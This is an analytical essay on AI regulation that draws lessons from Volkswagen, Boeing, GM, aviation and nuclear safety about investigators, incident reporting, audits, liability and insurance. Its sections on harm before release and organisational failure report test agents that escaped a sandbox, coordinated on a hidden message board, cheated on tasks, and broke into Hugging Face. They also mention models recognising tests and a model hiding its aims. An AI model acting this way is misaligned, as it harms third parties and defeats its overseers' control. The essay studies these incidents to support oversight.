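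A foreign regulator that had no stake in Volkswagen and controlled its access to a valuable market corrected the diesel failure. Similarly, China and the EU grounded the 737 MAX before the American regulator did. But a foreign regulator may want to help its own country's firms. The law professor Brandon Garrett found in *Too Big to Jail* (2014) that foreign companies convicted in American courts paid much larger fines on average than domestic ones. Such a bias could have affected the size of Volkswagen's penalty, but it couldn't have produced the emissions readings.

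### The argument that rules would help China

The American government has a stronger reason to protect its AI developers than Germany had to protect Volkswagen, because it sees AI as a source of military power as well as exports. In this view, strict rules wouldn't make anyone safer, because they would slow American developers and let Chinese ones overtake them, leaving the most dangerous technology with a government that cares less about safety or freedom.

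AI companies have used this argument too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning to the White House about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI also argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. Mark Zuckerberg had prepared a similar argument in his notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

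Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, replies that the argument depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained by avoiding regulation will last, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that getting ahead makes a country safer despite the risks of moving fast.

His strongest evidence is against the first assumption. On a website where users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. American companies had far more computing power, but ideas spread through published research, open-weight models and researchers who changed jobs. The gap hasn't closed since. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 China's best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, Epoch AI,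 a research group, had estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

But a short lead is easier to lose, so the same evidence could support either side. If America is only three months ahead, a rule that delays its research by three months would end the lead. And if AI is speeding up AI research, a lead of a few months may be worth more than it used to be.

The strength of the China argument therefore depends on what a rule slows down. A two-week review before each release makes customers wait, but the developer can keep training its next model, so its research lead barely changes. A limit on how fast developers may improve their models would reduce that lead every month unless Chinese developers accepted one too. Requiring incident reports or protecting whistleblowers would take hardly any time. The argument is a serious objection to a limit that binds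 only American developers, but a weak one to the other rules.

Abiri bases his claim that good rules needn't hold companies back partly on studies of environmental law. AI rules might cost more than environmental rules, so this part of his reply is less certain. On the third assumption, he argues that racing without safeguards would expose America itself to cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that nobody can control. Leading the race would do little to protect a country from an accident with its own model.

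Chinese developers also operate less freely than the argument implies. In 2023, partly to support its industry, China dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, but it kept its security assessments and political controls. Each government can cite the other's leniency to justify its own.

Volkswagen's history also casts doubt on whether leniency helps a national champion. For years, European authorities spared the company the cost of making cleaner diesels, but it then paid far more in America. An AI developer that avoids scrutiny at home could likewise end up paying more after a serious accident, although the people harmed would presumably bear much of the loss.

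### Signs of leniency in AI

The clearest sign of leniency in the United States is the effort to override state AI laws. In 2025, Google asked the federal government to override state laws that affect frontier models. That May, the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

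A single national law would be cheaper to comply with than 50 different state laws. But overriding state laws without an equally strict federal law would leave nobody to act when the federal government chooses not to. State attorneys general led the cases against Meta, and eight of them are now suing OpenAI.

Anthropic has asked for stronger regulation than most developers have, but it has also proposed overriding some state laws. Politico published Anthropic's draft federal bill on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and it relied on outside evaluators who would not have needed a licence. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A company that drafts a law it would have to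 obey has a conflict of interest, though Congress was free to ignore the draft.

Developers and their investors also spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, launched in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Anthropic put $20 million into a rival group that supports AI safeguards. These contributions are evidence that people in the industry are trying to influence regulation, but proving capture would require evidence that the money changed what officials did. The Senate's 99 votes suggest that industry attempts to influence regulation don't always succeed.

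The main sign of leniency in Europe is the delay of the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These rules were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. In 2025, Airbus, the French AI developer Mistral and dozens of other European companies had asked for a two-year pause.

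The companies got much of what they wanted, but another reason for the delay was that the technical standards firms were supposed to follow weren't ready. The postponement left the separate duties for frontier models in place, and the same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people. The delay is therefore better evidence of how Europe treats businesses that use AI than of leniency toward frontier developers, most of which are American.

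### When the government punished a developer for its limits

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic doesn't fit either explanation of leniency. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces wouldn't use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

The courts have disagreed about whether it could do so. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In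 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

A regulator that served the AI industry, or a government that wanted to protect a champion at any cost, wouldn't have done this to a leading AI company. The administration also imposed export controls on Anthropic's best models in June. American developers can't count on the protection that Volkswagen had in Germany.

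But the Pentagon punished a developer for wanting more limits on how customers use its model, which could discourage other developers from asking for similar limits. The American government seems to care more about winning the AI race than about protecting any particular company. That may be as dangerous as protecting a champion, because a cautious company then risks losing business from its own government as well as from other customers.

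### Whether Europe could do for AI what America did for diesel

The EU has some of the advantages that made American regulators effective against Volkswagen. Most frontier developers are foreign, so Europe has fewer profits and jobs to protect. Its market is large, and the Commission can order a model withdrawn from it or fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. The Commission also supervises frontier models itself, so developers can't choose the most lenient national authority as carmakers did.

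But its independence has limits. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe planned seven huge AI computing centres, according to Xinhua. A regulator that wants a European industry may hesitate to set strict precedents. European businesses also depend on American models, and Abiri notes that the Trump administration has pressed its allies to regulate AI lightly. American regulators faced much less risk when they acted against a German carmaker that sold relatively few diesels in their country.

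Developers may also threaten to leave. Sam Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but took this back within days. Leaving would cost a developer a lot of revenue, but it would also deprive European companies of the best tools, so both sides have reason to avoid it.

Europe would also need an equivalent of the West Virginia study for AI. The university could buy or borrow a few cars and measure their exhaust on public roads. Outsiders can pay to use an AI model, but the model may recognise their tests, and the developer keeps most records of ordinary use private. The AI Act lets the Commission demand information and evaluate models itself. This could help if the Commission asks for records of real use and doesn't rely only on tests that developers expect.

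Even a regulator with good evidence couldn't protect Europeans just by closing its market. A car that Volkswagen can't sell in California won't pollute Los Angeles, but an AI agent running in an American data centre can attack a European hospital that has never bought it. Banning the sale of OpenAI's models in Australia wouldn't have prevented the Medicare breach. Europe could still refuse to let a developer sell any models there until the developer made its internal work safer. Europe would probably need new legal powers to do that, and the developer's home government would likely object.

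## What the cases share and where frontier AI differs

The table compares the eight cases, counting Tesla and Cruise separately.

| Case | Cause | Who first had evidence of danger | What corrected it | Does AI have the cause? | Does AI have the corrective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Note 7 | A hurried launch and tests that missed the faults | Phone owners | Recall and withdrawal | Yes, at OpenAI at least | Yes for obvious faults in hosted models, no for open weights |
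| Boeing 737 MAX | A design commitment, with Boeing staff doing much of the checking | A Boeing test pilot | Regulators abroad, then at home, grounded it | Partly, in training methods | In the EU; in the US only by improvised means |
| GM ignition switch | Warnings lost between departments | GM's engineers | A family's lawyer exposed the changed switch, and GM recalled the cars | Yes, at OpenAI in 2026 | Weakly, because outsiders can't take a hosted model apart |
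| Vioxx | A slow harm with an innocent explanation | Scientists who knew how the drug worked | A placebo trial that Merck ran for another purpose | Yes, for slow harms | No |
| Social media | Competition for attention | The companies' own researchers | State lawsuits, so far only in part | Yes, in companion apps and free chatbots | Yes, states are suing |
| Tesla Autopilot | Weak checks on drivers, in a product Tesla could patch later | Federal crash investigators | A software recall of uncertain effect | Yes, developers can also patch later | Patches yes, a regulator to demand them mostly no |
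| Cruise | Reports that left out the worst part of a crash | Cruise's staff | California suspended its permits | Possible but unproven | No federal permit to suspend |
| Volkswagen diesels | Software that recognised the test, and lenient home regulators | Volkswagen's engineers | University researchers and American regulators | Partly, since models may recognise tests | Partly, in the EU |

In five of these cases (Boeing, General Motors, social media, Cruise and Volkswagen), people inside the company had the evidence first, but somebody outside forced the correction. Samsung and Merck withdrew their own products, but only after Samsung's phones had burned in public and a safety board had recommended stopping Merck's trial. This doesn't prove that companies usually ignore their staff, because the table leaves out companies that acted on a warning in time.

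The outsiders succeeded because they could examine the product themselves or stop its sale, and both are harder with AI. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, food, drugs and aviation. In those industries, governments commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, makers must show that their products are safe enough, and inspectors come back to check. AI relies mainly on developers governing themselves. The White House accord of September 2026 changed little because, as Wheeler points out in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), it lets companies define the scope of their own oversight.

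### Harm before release

The eight products did their damage after their makers released them, but an AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of how well several of the company's models could hack. OpenAI ran the models as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet. It left out many of the safeguards that customers' models have because it wanted to see the models' full ability. Agents stuck on difficult tasks found a way to leave messages for one another and then to get online. They went looking for answers, guessed that Hugging Face might have them, and broke into its systems without any human telling them to.

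Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. Most of the agents had already found the expected answer by cheating. They carried on because they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had found it. Some agents refused to take part, and one described the hacking as "clearly unethical".

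A regulator who checked models at the point of sale would probably have seen very little of this hacking. The model that did most of it was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the company would have had no reason to submit it for approval. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was a product, but customers get it with safeguards. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

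The break-in also happened during a safety test. A law that only required more tests before release would create more chances for such accidents, so it would also have to regulate the conditions in which tests are run. Drug law already does this by letting the FDA stop a trial before it begins. But a drug trial endangers the people who take the drug, and Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test.

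Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The damage at Hugging Face was fairly limited, though the agents copied some private code and data.

### What only the developer can find out

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI's security staff noticed odd activity on their network on 19 July and connected it with the break-in the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. So for several days neither company knew who was responsible, even though OpenAI had the records that could have shown this.

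METR (2026) later investigated with OpenAI's cooperation. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They concentrated on the week of the break-in, and OpenAI could redact their report. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they pointed out. They couldn't have done this work if OpenAI had refused, whereas the West Virginia researchers didn't need Volkswagen's permission to drive its cars, and a Wisconsin police officer could examine a wrecked Cobalt without asking General Motors.

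Investigators of AI do have one advantage over those who examine a faulty switch, because the agents wrote out much of their reasoning. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. Investigators could learn a great deal from such a record, but only if the developer lets them read it.

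### One product with countless uses

An ignition switch has one job, and engineers can list most of the conditions it must work in. Such a list is difficult to make even for an AI tool with one job. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes software from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A general-purpose model may help doctors, bank clerks and lonely teenagers, and nobody can test every such use beforehand.

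A model with so many uses is also harder to withdraw. Airlines could still fly their other aircraft after regulators grounded the 737 MAX. When Anthropic shut off Mythos and Fable in June 2026, every customer lost access, including those unrelated to the government's concern about foreign access. If a model harms one group of users, the developer has to weigh that harm against the disruption to every business that depends on it. Developers can sometimes block a single use, as Anthropic does with some hacking and biology in Fable, but only if they can distinguish it from harmless uses.

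### Capabilities that change faster than rules

An agent at OpenAI left the first note for other agents on 12 May 2026. Sixty days later, agents were breaking into another company. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but had designed the controls based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

Lawmakers move much more slowly. In September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The problem is real, since OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its hacking agents soon. But the argument is also convenient for Johnson, whose party's president opposes federal legislation, and Congress had also failed to agree. The SAFE AI Act, one of the bills in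 Congress, partly allows for the pace of change. Hashim and colleagues note that it would almost immediately give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model, long before most of its other measures took effect.

### Harm that allows no second attempt

Every industry in the table learned from accidents, often from more than one. The people most worried about AI fear accidents that would leave little chance to learn, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI that humans can no longer control. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the Knight Institute essay, treats biosecurity as the most concrete of these catastrophic risks. If a developer discovered that its model had helped someone make a pathogen, it could switch the model off within minutes, but the disease would keep spreading.

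Suppose a technology has a 2 percent chance of a disaster each year. If each disaster kills a few hundred people and leads to rules that halve the risk, the technology gradually becomes safer. But if the first disaster is final, the risk has to be reduced some other way. At a constant 2 percent a year, the chance of getting through 50 years without a disaster is only about 36 percent (0.98 to the power of 50).

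Near misses are the obvious substitute. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, safety engineers believe that people can often foresee and avoid catastrophic accidents if they learn enough from near misses. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and tightened its rules. After the most severe kind of alert, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which NASA failed to do the night before Challenger's launch.

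Near misses are a good guide only if the worst outcomes have the same causes as the milder ones. Agents that cheat on tests leave plenty of evidence, but a model that hid its aims until it could succeed might cause no near misses at all. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. METR's low estimate of the risk from Anthropic's July models rested mainly on the models' limited abilities, so it offers little reassurance about much more capable ones.

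### Whether organisations fail the same way everywhere

Some would say these differences matter less than they seem, because organisations cause most disasters, whatever their products. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes this view as a basis of modern safety engineering, which holds that safety depends on how people, machines and controls work together.

Events in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in support this claim. In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test, but on-call staff said there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July OpenAI took a service offline after agents overloaded it and gained control of it. The leaders in charge of the response still didn't know that the message board existed. Testing resumed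 on 7 July, and four days later the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

General Motors failed to pass warnings between departments over many years, and OpenAI did much the same in six weeks. Duball also cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI's executives had called for faster model testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. If the report is right, haste contributed too, although that doesn't show that a rival caused the haste.

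Better communication would have stopped the agents sooner, but it wouldn't have removed their tendency to cheat. OpenAI found that one training run had increasingly rewarded complicated forms of cheating, which may have taught the model to use them. The General Motors case didn't involve this risk, because a switch can't learn to get around its tests.

### Whether mature industries have much to teach

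Some people who think about AI safety conclude the opposite, that most practices from aviation and medicine won't work in AI research. A pilot's checklist is useful because engineers understand the aircraft and investigators know what caused earlier crashes. AI researchers often don't know what to put on the list, and they can't rehearse a failure that nobody has imagined. If a company adopts expensive procedures that don't fit its work, its staff may get used to following them without thinking, which can also lead to normalization of deviance. On this view, only a few habits are worth borrowing, such as reporting mistakes without fear of blame and encouraging junior crew to challenge the captain.

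OpenAI's experience partly supports this objection, since its sandbox had passed tests and the agents escaped through unknown flaws. But many of its repairs were ordinary security measures. It isolated risky work from other networks, stopped giving many agents the same credentials, and arranged for alarms to reach someone who could act on them. Other repairs needed new research, such as teaching agents to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. The objection is therefore strong as applied to making a model behave well, but much weaker as applied to running a laboratory that tests dangerous models.

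The objection also applies less to institutions than to checklists. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of work that compares AI with nuclear technology, finds that researchers borrow ideas about regulators' powers, liability and accident investigation. None of these requires knowing in advance how a model will fail.

### Whether institutions will have time to adapt

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI could transform society and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations can change. One reason, according to the Knight Institute essay, is that organisations in many fields where mistakes are dangerous still use simple statistical models, largely because nobody can foresee how a more complex one will behave in every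 situation. Cautious buyers can therefore slow AI adoption even where no law requires approval, which gives institutions time to learn from small failures.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend serious reform of institutions, not simply waiting. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. They also doubt that AI can yet take over AI research, because expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers that leading agents produced in their first tests.

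Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a rival view held by many people in AI safety. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years and soon surpass the most capable humans at almost every mental task. The world would then change radically within years, whereas electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. If this view is right, institutions would have very little time to learn by trial and error.

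Even if Kapoor and colleagues are right that adoption is slow, that limits only the harms that depend on adoption. A hospital that hasn't bought a diagnostic model can't be misled by it. But Hugging Face hadn't adopted OpenAI's prototype, and the Australian agency hadn't adopted the other OpenAI agent that entered its Medicare portal. Organisations that are slow to change may even be easier to attack, because they often run old software. Resilience is a good answer to such attacks, since a hospital with reliable backups is better protected against an intruding agent, whoever built it, but it would help much less against a harm from which nobody could recover.

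## Remedies that worked elsewhere and what each needs to work for AI

In 1956 Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 and advertised its cars as safer. The campaign gave Ford no advantage, and Henry Ford II reportedly grumbled that his manager was "selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars". Three years later Volvo fitted a better belt as standard, let its competitors copy it, and became known for safety. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) uses these stories to argue for rewarding careful AI developers with tax credits, government contracts and prizes.

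Rewards like these work only if AI's customers behave more like Volvo's than like Ford's. From 1968 American law required seat belts in new cars, so no carmaker could lose a sale by fitting them to a rival that left them out. Other remedies also either help a willing firm to be more careful or bind every rival at once. The difference matters in a race because a firm that is careful alone may lose its customers.

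### Investigators with no power to punish

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. Since 1975 it has been independent of the Department of Transportation, so it can criticise the department's aviation regulator, the FAA, as freely as an airline. It can demand documents and wreckage. Manufacturers' engineers help with its investigations, but their lawyers may not, and nobody can use its reports as evidence in a suit for damages, so companies have less reason to hide what went wrong.

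The National Transportation Safety Board can only recommend changes. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in 1996, killing 230 people, the board asked the FAA within months to make airliners' tanks less flammable. The FAA didn't issue a rule until 2008. The board says regulators and companies have adopted more than 80 percent of its recommendations, though that doesn't show how many crashes those changes prevented.

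The board relies most on its legal right to the evidence. AI has no investigator with that right. METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI let it, and it examined just one company. A public board could compare that break-in with the similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta if a law made developers keep their logs and hand them over. It would also need authority to investigate accidents that happen before a model's release.

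### Near misses and shared flight data

On 1 December 1974 the crew of a TWA jet approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

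Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others in American aviation. The FAA pays for the scheme but doesn't run it, because pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could take away their licences. The FAA also waives the penalty for most unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days.

Airlines later began to pool data as well. In 1997 airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Higgins writes in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that the group decided early on that airlines wouldn't compete on safety. The group's analysts study recordings from ordinary flights so they can spot problems, such as pilots approaching a certain runway too fast, before they cause a crash.

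The risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA, which credits new aircraft and regulations as well as the team's work. The starting rate was unusually high. The government set its target of an 80 percent cut in 1997, just after two crashes had killed 340 people in one year, so the rate would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. Because most deaths happen in a few large crashes, a little luck also changes the figure a lot. The team probably saved lives, but nobody has worked out how much of the fall it caused.

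Pooled data also helps only if somebody acts on it. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then reviewed data the FAA already had before the collision, covering the nearby airport from October 2021 to December 2024. It found 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner had come within about a mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically.

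### What AI developers must report

California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Fines under the New York law go up to $1 million for one violation and $3 million for repeated ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The law's heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine would be less than 0.2 percent of their revenue for the year. New York's attorney general has at least set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes's *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

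Both deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident. A 72-hour rule would have cut the time OpenAI took to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach from 83 days to 57, which is still slow. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI discovered the breach, and only better monitoring inside the company could have shortened that period.

The laws may not even cover that case. Under the definitions quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts if it causes death or bodily injury. New York's threshold for a catastrophic risk is the same as California's. Neither the Medicare breach nor the Hugging Face break-in hurt anyone physically, so a developer could argue that it needn't report similar incidents. Pilots' reports to NASA are useful largely because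 they describe events in which nobody was hurt.

New York's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. But backslashN (2026) points out in an online forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that most of Anthropic's recent frontier models used no more than that. An incident involving one of those models might therefore fall outside the law, even if the model was among the best in the world.

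The reports are exempt from New York's public records law. Secrecy can be useful, since pilots report more freely when their names are withheld. But NASA publishes their reports without the names so that other pilots can learn from them. If New York just files its reports away, Google's engineers will learn nothing from an accident at OpenAI, as TWA's pilots learned nothing from United's. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange the reports through a secure system that financial regulators already use. Higgins would go further and put a button in every AI product that sends users' reports to a shared safety body as well as to the developer.

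### Why nuclear operators let rivals inspect them

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the owners of other American reactors feared that one more accident anywhere could close them all. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The industry's chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting, and the operators' shared insurer charges more for plants with bad grades.

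The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj uses almost the same phrase for AI companies and recommends INPO as a model for them.

Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell from about seven per plant in 1980 to less than one a year by the end of the 1990s. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission was tightening its own rules during the same period, so the drop can't all be credited to INPO. Both INPO and the commission also failed to notice that acid was leaking onto the steel lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. When workers found the damage in 2002, the acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid.

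INPO seems to have needed the commission's backing. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the utility's board, and the two top executives soon left.

INPO also had the advantage that most American utilities were regional monopolies, so an engineer from Ohio who saw weaknesses at a Pennsylvania plant couldn't use them to win its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, and they probably wouldn't let each other's engineers examine their training methods. AI companies do share a reputation to some extent, since a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all. But a company might also gain from a rival's disgrace if the public blamed only the rival.

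In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the evaluators will come from several organisations, check safety practices and report incidents. They had started work by November. However, a bank can't remove its supervisors, while Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily and could withdraw it.

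Access to confidential evidence doesn't settle every question either. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure which interpretation was right.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. California and New York have no such requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Auditors must be knowledgeable about frontier-model safety and have no financial conflicts of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Developers must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted version of the report.

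The auditor judges whether the company has substantially complied with the act and whether its internal controls work, but not whether its models are safe. Boeing had followed the established certification process for the 737 MAX, and the plane was still unsafe. This kind of audit would be good at catching a developer that breaks its own safety rules but poor at catching one whose rules are too weak.

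### Watching drugs, aircraft and cars after they are sold

Three years after Merck withdrew Vioxx, Congress gave the FDA power to order new studies and warning labels for drugs already on sale. It also told the agency to build a monitoring system, now called Sentinel, which analyses insurer and hospital records that show both who took a drug and who later fell ill.

Sentinel can ease concerns about a drug as well as confirm them. After the FDA approved the blood thinner Pradaxa in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. In 2012 it used the new system to compare Pradaxa with the older drug warfarin and found that patients starting on Pradaxa didn't seem to bleed more. Doctors may have reported more cases because the drug was new. AI incident counts can also be skewed by how readily people report incidents, and AI has no equivalent of Sentinel to correct for this.

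The system works because someone other than the manufacturer has records of both who used the product and who was later harmed. Nobody has both kinds of record for chatbots. OpenAI's logs don't show which users later went to hospital, and hospital records rarely show which patients had been talking to a chatbot. Researchers could recruit volunteers willing to share both, but they would need a great many to detect a small effect.

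Congress reformed aircraft certification in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's path without the pilot's input, as Boeing's MCAS did. The FAA approves the individual manufacturer employees who do checks on its behalf, and it can fine managers who interfere with them. These changes fix the particular faults that let MCAS through, provided the FAA has enough expert staff to use what it learns.

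The reform also shows how commercial pressure can return. The law required new aircraft to have modern crew alerts after two years. Boeing hadn't finished certifying two versions of the 737 MAX by then, and Congress exempted them from the deadline in exchange for other safety improvements. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers hadn't put back four bolts. The FAA then limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month until its quality improved. No American regulator has clear authority to restrict an AI developer's speed so directly.

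Recall powers are also stronger for cars than for AI. NHTSA can order a recall, so carmakers usually agree to one before it does. General Motors paid the agency $35 million, then the maximum fine, for its delay over the ignition switch. Congress raised the maximum to $105 million the following year. The EU can now order an AI model off its market, but no order can recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

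### Making developers pay for harm

Liability makes a firm pay for the losses it causes. It could help with a race because it applies to every firm a court can reach, and a firm can't always excuse itself by showing that its competitors did the same thing. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe a 1932 case about tugboats without working radio receivers. Few tugs had them, but the court found the owner at fault because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, a court could find an AI developer negligent for omitting a cheap safeguard that every rival also omits. Kierans and colleagues add that voluntary standards can help courts decide what is reasonable, so even rules without penalties may have some effect.

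However, more liability doesn't always reduce accidents. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers involving small aircraft more than 18 years old. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that the chance of an accident then fell by about 13.6 percent. Owners flew a little less and took more care because they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. The finding is relevant to companies that deploy AI agents and could supervise them more closely, but much less relevant to third parties such as Hugging Face, which can do little to control somebody else's agent.

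Liability can work for AI only if victims can show what harmed them. The European Commission dropped a proposed AI liability directive in early 2025. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the new safety law, so people injured by a model there must rely on ordinary negligence and product law. The lawsuits against OpenAI will show how well that works.

### When an insurer can restrain its customers

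A company can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a developer has $10 billion, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that its models cause $20 billion of damage. A safeguard costing $80 million a year would halve that chance. Without insurance, the developer can lose only its $10 billion, so the safeguard saves it an expected $50 million a year and isn't worth buying. If the developer must insure the full $20 billion and the premium reflects its risk, the safeguard cuts the premium by $100 million a year, so the developer buys it. But if the insurer charges everyone the same, the safeguard saves the developer nothing. Insurance then weakens the developer's incentive to be careful, which economists call moral hazard.

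Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when an insurer's checks outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Insurers have sometimes enforced safety codes, audited policyholders and paid for safety research. At other times they have set prices too low to win business, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than a firm's own customers, because the market already punishes a firm whose product hurts its buyers.

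He had expected the main problem in AI to be developers too poor to pay for a disaster. He took $20 billion as roughly the most that insurers could cover for one company, and found that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon could easily pay it. He was less sure that the smaller companies could. But he concluded that other pressures mattered more, including the race for market share. His intuition is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash.

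On this view, the insurer is valuable mostly because it inspects developers with its own money at stake. Trout recommends requiring developers to insure against catastrophes only, ideally through a single mutual insurer that they own together, because competing insurers might cut prices and standards to win customers, which would start another race. He would also bar a developer from using an insurer that it owns alone. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea, though his employer didn't pay for the research.

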